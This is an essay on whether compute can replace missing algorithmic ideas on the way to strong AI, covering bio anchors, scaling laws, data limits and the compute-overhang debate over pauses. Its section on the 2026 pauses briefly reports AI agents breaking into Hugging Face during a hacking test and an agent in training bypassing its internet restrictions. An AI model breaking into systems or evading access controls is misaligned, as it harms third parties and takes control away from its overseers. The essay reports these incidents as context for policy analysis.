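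Clever animals outside the human line may offer the best evidence about how much luck the evolution of intelligence required. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved complex learning, memory and tool use, and so did crows and elephants on their own branches. This makes it less likely that the path from worm to octopus depended on extraordinary luck. We learn little from this about earlier steps, such as the origin of neurons, or about the step from elephant-level to human-level intelligence, for which we have no second example. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program's methods can't.

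### The brain as a yardstick

Cotra wanted to know how much training compute it would take to build transformative AI with the methods of 2020. By transformative, she meant having at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody could calculate the amount directly, so she started from several biological quantities, which she called anchors, though she didn't expect anyone to re-run evolution. The table gives her median estimates, along with the weights that Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* reports.

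| Anchor | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³¹ FLOP | 15% |
| Human genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

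The three estimates for a brain-sized network differ in how much experience is needed to measure whether a change improved the model. For a model that predicts the next word, the result is available immediately, whereas for one that learns to run a company, it might take years. Cotra considered the amount of experience needed her largest source of uncertainty.

The lifetime anchor is the most interesting for brute force because it is within reach. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs about 10²⁴ in the first 32 years of life. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because neural networks need far more experience than people do to learn. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and DeepMind's AlphaStar was trained on the computer game StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes. Cotra then ruled out amounts of computation that companies had already used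 without producing transformative AI, which raised her median estimate to 10²⁸ operations.

Grok 4's training run used 500 times as much computation as Cotra's raw lifetime figure, but only a twentieth as much as the adjusted one. Both figures assume the methods of 2020. If methods improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, matching the run with 2020 methods would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP. Developers have therefore probably passed the adjusted lifetime figure by a factor of ten, but have reached only about a hundredth of Cotra's next anchor.

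Cotra's median date for transformative AI, around 2050, now looks late to many forecasters. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, traces this mainly to her assumption that methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the measured rate was closer to 200%. A later version of the model gives a date of about 2030 with measured growth rates. That correction concerns how fast effective computation grows, and doesn't show that any of the anchors is the right amount of computation.

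Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, reversed Cotra's question by asking what researchers could build with a given amount of computation. He imagined that computers had become 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a trillion times, faster in 2016, so that a project like GPT-3 or AlphaStar could use 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³. With the ideas of 2020, researchers could then train a brain-sized model to play all 30,000 games in an online shop, or train a text, audio and video predictor with 10¹⁷ weights. They could also simulate a human brain with roughly the right wiring for a year, and repeat this 10 billion times with variations. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would have a 90% chance of arriving within five years in this scenario, and he read Cotra's estimates as implying about 50%.

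One of Kokotajlo's projects is an evolving virtual world. Cotra estimates that 10³⁵ FLOP is still a million times too little for this, so Kokotajlo lists shortcuts. The designers could start with large-brained land animals, reduce the energy that brains need, and scatter around machines that dispense food to any animal that solves a reasoning puzzle. These seem like good ideas, but they again replace computation with understanding.

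The essay conveys how large 10³⁵ is more convincingly than it shows that 10³⁵ is enough. Another of its projects involves fifty thousand generations of artificial evolution, but nobody knows whether a useful system would take that many or fifty billion. For blind search on this scale, no measurements connect computation to results.

### What scaling buys

For language models, there are such measurements. Researchers track a model's loss, which is the average of −log P over a text, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper that introduced Chinchilla, trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

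L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that remains even with an infinitely large network and infinite text, because what somebody will write next can't be predicted perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on finite text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

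The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

More computation can reduce only the last two terms, which together make up the reducible loss. Halving the network term takes 2^(1/α), or about 7.7, times as many weights. Halving the text term takes 2^(1/β), or about 11.9, times as many tokens. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, halving both takes 7.7 × 11.9, or about 90, times as much compute. If the developer divided the original budget optimally, no other combination of network size and amount of text would halve the reducible loss with less compute.

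The 2022 exponents were probably wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed part of the data from the 2022 paper's charts and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had apparently stopped before it found the best values. The new exponents were about 0.35 and 0.37, which lowers the increase in compute needed for halving to a factor of about 50. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) had fitted a different set of training texts with both exponents at 0.353, which also gives a factor of about 50.

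Suppose a training run costs $300 million. With the same chips and methods, halving the reducible loss would cost $15 billion to $27 billion, and halving it again would cost $700 billion to $2.5 trillion. Cheaper chips and better methods reduce these costs over time, but spending more money alone won't let a later developer overtake a leader who has already spent the $300 million.

How far the formula holds is also uncertain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports its main practical advice, that network and text should grow at about the same rate. Predicting the loss itself is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small runs and checked it on larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. Forecasts for a run a thousand times larger than those used to fit the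 formula are therefore likely to have sizeable errors.

### From loss to capability

Even a perfect forecast of the loss wouldn't reveal what a model can do. A loss of 1.94 means that Chinchilla gave the right token a typical probability of about 14%. Under the formula, infinite computation would raise this to 18%. That gain of four percentage points sounds too small to separate a 2022 language model from strong AI.

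Small reductions in a language model's average loss might matter more than they seem to, partly because most tokens are either easy or impossible to predict, and few depend on real understanding. In a long mathematical proof, a handful of tokens may contain the decisive idea. A model that gets better at predicting those tokens becomes much more capable, even though its average loss barely changes.

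Small errors also compound over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent and fatal, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time. A steady improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore look like a sudden jump in what the model can do.

A lower loss might, however, bring little more than better imitation of human text. The formula doesn't cover abilities that the text doesn't demonstrate. It is a guide to how well a recipe works at prediction, but it doesn't show whether prediction is the right task.

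### When the text runs out

Kokotajlo's imagined text predictor needs 10¹⁷ tokens, but his scenario supplies only the computation, not the data. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* that people have written about 300 trillion (3 × 10¹⁴) tokens of usable public text. That is about 1/300 of what the predictor needs, although Kokotajlo also meant to use video and audio.

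Real training runs will reach this limit much sooner. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per weight, which is close to the best ratio for a fixed amount of training compute. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a network with 15 trillion weights, and training it would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This is about 54 times Grok 4's training compute, enough to roughly halve the reducible loss once more.

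Developers can train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes work almost as well as new text, while further passes help less and less. If four passes count fully as new text, the limit on compute rises 16-fold, because the network can also grow fourfold. That allows perhaps one and a half halvings instead of one.

Companies often train small networks on far more tokens than Chinchilla's training-optimal ratio suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they do this deliberately, because small networks are cheaper to run afterwards. Qwen2.5-32B may have been trained on more than 500 tokens per weight. Such models need better text more than they need more computation, and developers now also train on text generated by other models. Some of this text helps a lot, especially if a program can check that it is correct, but the check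 then supplies something that computation alone does not.

### Practice and longer answers

Reinforcement learning lets a model keep learning after developers run out of text to train it on. They need only problems and a way to check the answers, so the model can train on problems that no human has solved in writing. But learning this way takes a lot of computation. A text predictor gets a correction for every token, while a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit of information.

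Computation also helps after training. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated attempts with an open model on a set of real programming problems. The model solved 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% in 250 attempts, where a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed automatic tests, so more computation made up for a good deal of missing skill.

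Repeated attempts help only if something can pick out the correct one. When Brown and colleagues had no automatic check and relied on a majority vote or another model's judgement, the improvement stopped after a few hundred attempts. If a single attempt has no chance of succeeding, more attempts don't help either. Repeated attempts and reinforcement learning are both good at making rare successes reliable, which fits the finding that even random rewards improved some Qwen models. There is less evidence that either can produce an ability that the base model shows no trace of.

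This makes premise 4 much more convincing for mathematics and programming than for fields such as business strategy, where checking an answer can take years. One of the main open questions about the current recipe is whether skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other problems.

### Running automated researchers

A developer might use computation to look for a missing idea. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, is an early example. A user supplies a program and a second program that scores it. A language model proposes changes to the first program, the scorer runs the result, and AlphaEvolve keeps the best versions as starting points. This works like evolution, except that the mutations come from a model trained on a great deal of code, so far fewer are useless than if they were random.

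AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that, according to Google, recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity, and it sped up one part of Gemini's training software by 23%, which cut training time by 1%. So AlphaEvolve slightly improved the training of a model like the ones it runs on. But it can only work on problems whose solutions can be scored quickly and automatically, and there is no such score for making a model more intelligent.

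Newer systems take on less well-defined work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This figure, from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, is hard to interpret because the company chose the categories, used its own models to make the ratings, and has a commercial interest in impressive numbers. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't mean research goes a quarter faster, because the remaining tasks may limit the overall pace.

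Outside tests so far suggest that these systems are much better at engineering than at research judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be strict judges of a rival version of their own paper. Still, the result fits the pattern that computation works best where success is easy to check.

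Forecasts for fully automated research are much larger. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year, meaning that better methods would improve models as much as multiplying training compute by a million. With the exponents above, that would divide the reducible loss by about 8 to 11. The guess assumes that AI systems already do all of an AI company's research and that the company moves as fast as it can.

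### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

How far computation can replace missing ideas depends largely on whether automated researchers would have enough chips to run their experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a company that suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers wouldn't have a thousand times as many chips.

Economists describe this kind of problem with a formula in which research output R depends on research labour H and experimental compute X:

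R = (½ H^ρ + ½ X^ρ)^(1/ρ).

ρ determines how easily H and X can replace each other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). Suppose H and X both start at 1, and H then rises to 1,000. If the elasticity is 2, output rises 266-fold. If it is one half, output doesn't quite double, even with a million researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got about 2.6 when they assumed that the size of a useful experiment stays the same, and roughly zero when they assumed that it grows with the largest AI models, so that a given stock of chips allows fewer and fewer experiments.

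Data from four companies aren't enough to tell which version is right. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues support the second version for the most important ideas, which may show their full value only at scale. But researchers might already notice in small experiments that an idea's advantage is growing, and a thousand times as many researchers could spend much longer choosing and analysing each experiment. An elasticity near zero seems too pessimistic because it rules out such gains.

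In either case, the largest developer benefits most, because it has the chips to run both many automated researchers and their experiments. A later developer with borrowed weights and a small budget can run a few automated researchers, which is useful but hardly brute force.

### Do present methods suffice?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, says that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. One of his best-known arguments is that a model that writes one token after another has some chance of error at each token, so the chance that its whole answer is correct should shrink exponentially with the answer's length. He also argues that text contains too little about the physical world, and that AI needs to learn a model of the world from video and other sensory data.

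The first argument has become much less convincing. It assumes that models can't notice and correct their mistakes, but reasoning models often do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. If errors were independent and any one of them caused failure, the chance of an error per minute of human work would have fallen from 18% to at most 0.07%. LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to dismiss because METR's tasks are mostly software work.

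Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks fail on problems that differ too much from their training examples, and that AI also needs explicit symbols and rules. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, tests roughly the ability to handle such unfamiliar problems. People can solve all of the games. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

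These results count against a strong version of Marcus's claim, though he still denied in September that Astra is AGI. He can reply that the gap between the two scores shows how much performance depends on conventional software around the network, and that systems such as AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof combine networks with exact symbolic checks. But a developer can add checkers and memory without understanding intelligence any better, so a hybrid system would be compatible with premise 4.

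Benchmark scores don't show how much of this progress came from computation. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. OpenAI has not published how much computation or how many new methods went into Astra. The scores are good evidence that progress in the field has not stalled, but much weaker evidence that another developer could have achieved them by applying more computation to last year's methods.

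The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) goes further in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects that language models will never scale to superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. He thinks human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. His evidence is the human cortex, which consists of many similar units and learns everything from farming to rocket design. A person can learn to operate a new kind of robot within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain first. Language models, by contrast, can't found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

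One obvious objection is that someone would have found such an algorithm by now, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes answers that simple ideas sometimes take a long time to find, as wheels on suitcases did. Another objection is that AI systems may find the algorithm, in which case scaling would lead to it after all. Byrnes doubts this because he expects language models to remain helpful tools, like earlier research software. He explicitly doesn't argue for his central claim that language models won't reach strong AI, so readers who don't already share it have little reason to be confident in it.

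Cotra gave little weight to her lifetime anchor partly because companies could already afford that much computation and had not built transformative AI with it. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, replies that nobody can run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He also thinks a computer could need less computation than the brain does. For example, if thirty neurons pass a signal around in a loop to produce a rhythm, a programmer can replace them with one line of code that calculates a sine wave. He considered it plausible that training would cost less than $10 million once researchers understood the algorithm. By 2025, he was guessing that one gaming graphics chip would be enough.

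On this view, premise 4 is false, since no affordable amount of computation makes up for the missing idea. Yet much of the stepping-stone argument still holds. Byrnes thinks strong AI will come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their findings, and that tens of thousands of people or groups could train such an AI once the method is known. A later developer would then already have plenty of computation, and would need the last published idea far more than the next generation of chips.

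## Would holding research back only cause a larger jump later?

Holding back research could make the arrival of strong AI more sudden, but only if several conditions hold together, and even then the delay would usually gain some time. If strong AI depends on an idea no one has found yet, and chips accumulate in the meantime, whoever finds the idea could use it at once on far more computers than exist today, and so could everyone who copies it. Some people conclude that it is safer to publish now, while chips are still relatively scarce.

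### What the argument claims

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagine that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. By the time someone finds them, there could be a computing overhang, meaning "tremendous amounts of cheap computing power available to run human-level artificial intelligences". Copies of the AI could then spread across this hardware until they outnumbered people, and each might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person.

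This definition is about running an AI, and language models have an overhang of this kind as soon as their training ends, even without a pause. Running one takes about two FLOP per weight per token, a third of what training takes. Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same chips could then generate about 7 million tokens a second. If each copy writes ten tokens a second, which is faster than people speak, the chips could run almost 700,000 copies. The real number would be lower because chips generate text less efficiently than they train.

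People who argue against pauses usually have training in mind. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, measures an overhang by how much leading developers could quickly increase their systems' capabilities, especially with larger training runs, if they were willing and free to.

A rough calculation shows how large the jump could be. Suppose methods normally improve threefold a year and training compute grows fourfold, so their product grows 12-fold. Then suppose that for five years nobody improves the methods or trains a larger model, but the chips available for the largest run still quadruple every year. When the pause ends, developers can use 4⁵, or 1,024, times as much training compute. That jump equals about 2.8 years of normal progress (log 1,024 / log 12). If spending instead stays flat during the pause and chips only get cheaper, by a factor of 1.41 a year, the jump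 equals about 0.7 years.

In both cases, AI is still years behind where it would have been without the pause. Opponents of a pause therefore have to show that the harm from the sudden progress afterwards would outweigh the benefit of the extra time. Their main reason is that safety researchers learn most from powerful systems, so a month of research with such a system is worth more than a month before it exists. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes this case, and adds that a moratorium on large training runs would directly enlarge the overhang. Takeoff means the period in which the first strong AI gives way to much more powerful successors.

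Sam Altman used the argument in early 2023, when he wrote that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination, partly "due to less of a compute overhang". Readers debate this passage in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. One later asked why someone with this worry would raise money to manufacture more AI chips. Another pointed out that if strong AI arrived soon, companies would still have plenty of room to increase their computing power, so the overhang would be large anyway. A third replied that Altman was probably comparing early strong AI with strong AI developed after a long halt, which might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't show that moving as fast as possible is better than moving steadily at half the speed.

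### Does chip production depend on AI?

In 2014, it was reasonable to treat chip progress as independent of AI. Manufacturers were improving processors for phones, office computers and video games, and would have kept doing so even if AI research had stopped.

This has changed, as Steve Newman describes in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Before ChatGPT came out in 2022, manufacturers were already making almost 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games. Their factories could easily switch to new designs, so there was a lot of manufacturing capacity that AI companies could take over. Newman reports that the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. AI progress drove much of this growth, so a halt in 2022 would have left far fewer AI chips for anyone to exploit later.

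By 2026, demand had overtaken supply. Rental prices for four-year-old chips had been falling, but they began to soar because customers wanted every available chip. Newman also cites a forecast that AI would use most of the world's computer memory production that year.

A chip shortage doesn't rule out a jump, though, because the owner of a data centre can move chips from ordinary customers to a much more valuable system within hours. A short pause would barely affect the number of chips, because companies would still finish the factories and data centres they had already started. Only a long halt would give investors time to cancel later ones.

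The overhang argument assumes that chips keep accumulating while research is held back. This is more plausible when one laboratory keeps a promising method secret than when all AI progress stops, which is the policy people usually use the argument against. If all progress stopped for ten years, demand for new chips would probably collapse, but if only one laboratory withheld a method, other companies would go on buying chips to run the products they already had.

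### Would a delay end suddenly?

Jeffrey Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) that legal bans rarely disappear overnight. When a ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it still exists, while the industry that opposes it has probably lost money and influence. Governments also tend to replace bans with rules. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences imposed a temporary ban on experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the ban after a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year. Authorities have since relaxed some of them, but the field is still more tightly regulated than before the ban.

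Stein-Perlman lists several ways a limit on AI training could end suddenly. A court could strike it down, a government could let it expire, or a foreign breakthrough could frighten politicians into repealing it. The last seems the most dangerous, because developers would then restart training in a hurry and with public money.

Secrecy can end even more abruptly than a law. If somebody leaks a method that one company has kept secret for three years, anyone with enough chips can try it the same day. But competitors may instead rediscover the method piece by piece and catch up gradually.

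Even if a pause ended suddenly, developers might not be able to use all their chips well. Stein-Perlman compares two simple models. In one, developers quickly return to the level they would have reached without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause leaves them a year behind. He expects the truth to lie between them. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP the year before, and AI products bring in revenue, staff and data that a paused company would lack. Heninger adds that a ban lasting more than a few years would drive researchers into other careers, and that they would return more slowly than investors.

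### Are only a few ideas missing?

A large jump also requires the missing ideas to arrive almost together. If a single idea makes chips 1,000 times as productive, its discoverer gets the whole gain at once. Ten ideas that each double productivity together give about the same gain, but if they arrive separately, developers and governments can react after each one. Gundlach and colleagues found that most improvements to language models reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, while the transformer reduced it by far more in large training runs.

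Secrecy can turn many small improvements into one large jump. If a company makes ten improvements and withholds them until it releases the finished system, competitors see the combined effect all at once instead of in ten small steps. This is a real drawback of withholding research, though it surprises only outsiders, because the company can study each step as it happens.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke used chess to estimate how much a better program can get out of old hardware. He had Stockfish 8, a modern chess program without a neural network, play 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. He limited the number of positions it could examine to imitate old computers, then worked out the year in which an ordinary PC would have been fast enough for each limit.

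Stockfish 8 matched Garry Kasparov's strength, an Elo rating of about 2,850, with the computing power of a 1994 PC. In 1997, Deep Blue used 480 special chess chips to beat him. Hippke concluded that better software was worth at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) revised the dates using measurements of Stockfish's actual speed on old machines. By the new estimate, Stockfish needed a PC from 1997 to match Kasparov, a level that the PC programs of the time did not reach until about 2006, so the gap was still roughly ten years. Extra computation also helped much more on slow machines. At the fastest setting, halving Stockfish's computation lowered its rating by 14 Elo points, so the faster version would score about 52% against the slower one. At the slowest setting, halving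 it lowered the rating by 335 points, so the faster version would score about 87%.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. The software therefore improved about 1.5-fold a year, while a good PC became only eight times as fast over the whole period. Hippke tested only quick games, so the ratio could be different in long ones.

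These experiments show how inefficiently people once used their computers, but there was no jump. Programmers closed the gap over about two decades, one improvement at a time. They also needed modern computers to do it, because Stockfish's developers test changes by having the program play thousands of fast games. A programmer in 1994 could have run Stockfish 8 but would have had great difficulty developing it, so part of the overhang that is obvious in hindsight was not available at the time.

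Strong AI may also depend more on its hardware than Stockfish does. Hippke found that a chess program based on a neural network needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old processor, and a larger network might not have run for lack of memory. If strong AI needs chips with a lot of fast memory, most of the world's older chips won't add to the overhang.

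Other problems have larger gaps than chess. LessWrong's entry on computing overhang cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But the algorithmic gain also took 15 years, an average improvement of about twofold a year.

### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

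Heninger looked for cases in which something outside a technology stopped its progress while an important input kept improving, and the technology then quickly caught up with its old trend. He found no good example in a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies of possible sudden progress, which together included several hundred graphs.

The land speed record came closest to showing a larger jump after a delay. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. After a jet-powered car broke the record, speeds rose extremely fast for two years and came close to the old trend, then stalled again.

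This case supports the earlier point about chips. Jet engines improved during the pause because air forces and airlines wanted them, while record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market. AI companies, by contrast, are among the main customers for the chips they use.

Heninger left out optical cables and particle accelerators, although their graphs show slow periods followed by rapid progress. Technical difficulties caused the delay in both cases. One generation of optical cable, for example, arrived late because it needed three changes at once, and then improved very quickly. Heninger had a good reason to exclude such cases, since he wanted to know what would happen after a government-imposed pause. But Muehlhauser and Bostrom were worried about this kind of delay, in which the algorithms are hard to find. The historical record is therefore more reassuring about pauses than about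 the original overhang scenario.

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a discussion of Heninger's results, one reader proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a counterexample. The treaty limited battleship construction until 1936, but aircraft continued to improve, and the United States then built aircraft carriers at an enormous rate during the Second World War. Heninger found apparent catch-up growth in the tonnage of the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not in the other great powers' navies. He then learned that the data were unreliable, with some figures off by a factor of ten. Another participant objected that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war with Japan. That seems right, and it suggests that a jump in AI might require both better inputs and a government willing to spend almost anything.

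It is hard to say how much Heninger's search should reassure us, because complete bans followed by complete repeal are so rare that he had few real tests. He examined American Prohibition because the government reversed it, but even there he could not find comparable production costs from before and after, so he learned little. His results do justify his own conclusion that a jump after a pause is a possibility rather than the default.

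### What if there are already enough chips?

Steven Byrnes accepts that an overhang would be dangerous but doubts that delaying research would make it much larger. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC of that time could run an AI with the abilities of the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, after a few years of work on its efficiency. About 130,000 of the graphics cards he had in mind had already been sold, apparently mostly to individuals. If he is right, a large overhang has existed for years, and finding the algorithm a little earlier can't prevent it.

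This reply is convincing if the danger depends on whether a few thousand people could run such an AI, but less so if the danger grows with the number of copies. A thousand times as many chips could run a thousand times as many artificial researchers, who might do in a week what would take the smaller group years. Byrnes's estimate is also far from established, since it assumes an algorithm nobody has discovered.

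At the other extreme, strong AI might need more computation than all existing chips can provide. There would then be no overhang, and a short delay would not create one. A delay adds the most danger between these extremes, when the world is just acquiring enough chips to run strong AI and each additional year makes the difference between running a few copies and running millions.

Publishing research can make matters worse if an overhang already exists. Bostrom argues that when hardware is plentiful and a last algorithmic idea sets off rapid progress, openness makes it more likely that a small group will gain control of the future. This is because, in his model of missing ideas, publishing all but the last idea helps a lone researcher far more than a large group.

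Cheap chips also mean that the expense of training and running the final system no longer protects large developers from competition. Someone who believes that strong AI needs only one more idea and a gaming PC therefore has a particularly good reason not to publish steps towards that idea. The overhang argument supports openness only while early discovery can still prevent the overhang.

### The pauses of 2026

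In the summer and autumn of 2026, leading developers paused some of their most advanced work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then stopped some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

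OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access. It said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

Pauses of a few weeks create hardly any overhang. Newman puts the doubling time of the world's AI computing capacity at seven months. At that rate, capacity grows by about 5% in two weeks and 81% in six months. Companies can use most of the new chips to serve customers who are already waiting.

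On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI already expected in its 2023 statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that coordination "to slow down at critical junctures" would be important, so Altman's promise is less of a reversal than it may seem. If OpenAI hurried earlier to have more time near the end, it should use that time at moments like this.

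A pause by the leaders delays progress less if followers keep going. Suppose all the leaders stop for six months, and the followers are four months behind, roughly the lag of the best open-weight models. If the followers advance independently at the normal speed, they catch up after four months and are two months ahead when the leaders return. The most advanced AI is then four months behind where it would have been without the pause, rather than six.

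Now suppose the followers depend entirely on the leaders' results. They still catch up in four months by copying what exists, but then they have nothing left to copy. When the pause ends, nobody has gone further than the leaders had when it began, so the pause has gained the full six months. The leaders can build a new lead as soon as they resume.

More generally, let P be the length of the pause and L the followers' lag, with P longer than L. If the followers advance at a fraction f of the normal speed once they have caught up, the pause gains

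P − f(P − L)

months. If the pause is shorter than the lag, it gains its full length whatever f is.

| Pause | Followers' lag | Gain if followers are independent | Gain if they advance at half speed | Gain if they depend on the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
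| 6 months | 8 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

These figures assume that the leaders resume at their old speed. If they instead jump straight back to their old trend, as the overhang argument predicts, the six-month pause causes no lasting delay. The most advanced AI would still stay at the same level for four to six months, which could be useful if a safety problem takes that long to solve, but it would then advance suddenly.

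Newman thinks Chinese developers rely substantially on American models for training data and for knowing where to focus, and that their progress might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. The evidence on distillation partly supports him. But DeepSeek and others have also developed their own methods, and a long pause would attract money and researchers to whoever was still working. Half speed is therefore a more plausible guess than either extreme, and it would make a six-month pause worth about five months.

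That estimate depends on all the leaders stopping together, which did not happen in 2026. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, days into OpenAI's second pause. When one company stops and its closest rivals are a few weeks behind, L is a few weeks, and if those rivals don't need its results, the gain is also a few weeks.

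## Can withholding research, code and models slow later developers?

Developers can slow others down by withholding trained weights, as long as training is expensive. Withholding ideas works less well unless nearly everyone does it, because a single published paper can reveal what many other groups have withheld. Proposals for limiting the spread of AI research range from choosing safer topics to outlawing some research. Stricter proposals could delay later developers for longer, but they would also do more harm to safety research, competition and freedom to publish.

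### Choosing safer topics

Differential technological development, a term from Bostrom, means trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of early proposals, describes a version for AI in which safety should progress faster than capability. Governments could pursue this through research grants without requiring anyone to keep anything secret.

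People often can't tell which kind of progress a project will bring. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that better computer networks could give a dangerous AI more machines to break into, but could also be harder to attack. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a list of open questions from an online series on AI strategy, includes whether researchers should promote brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) and which problems are safe to discuss at all. Hindsight doesn't always settle such questions. Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about RLHF more than five years after its publication.

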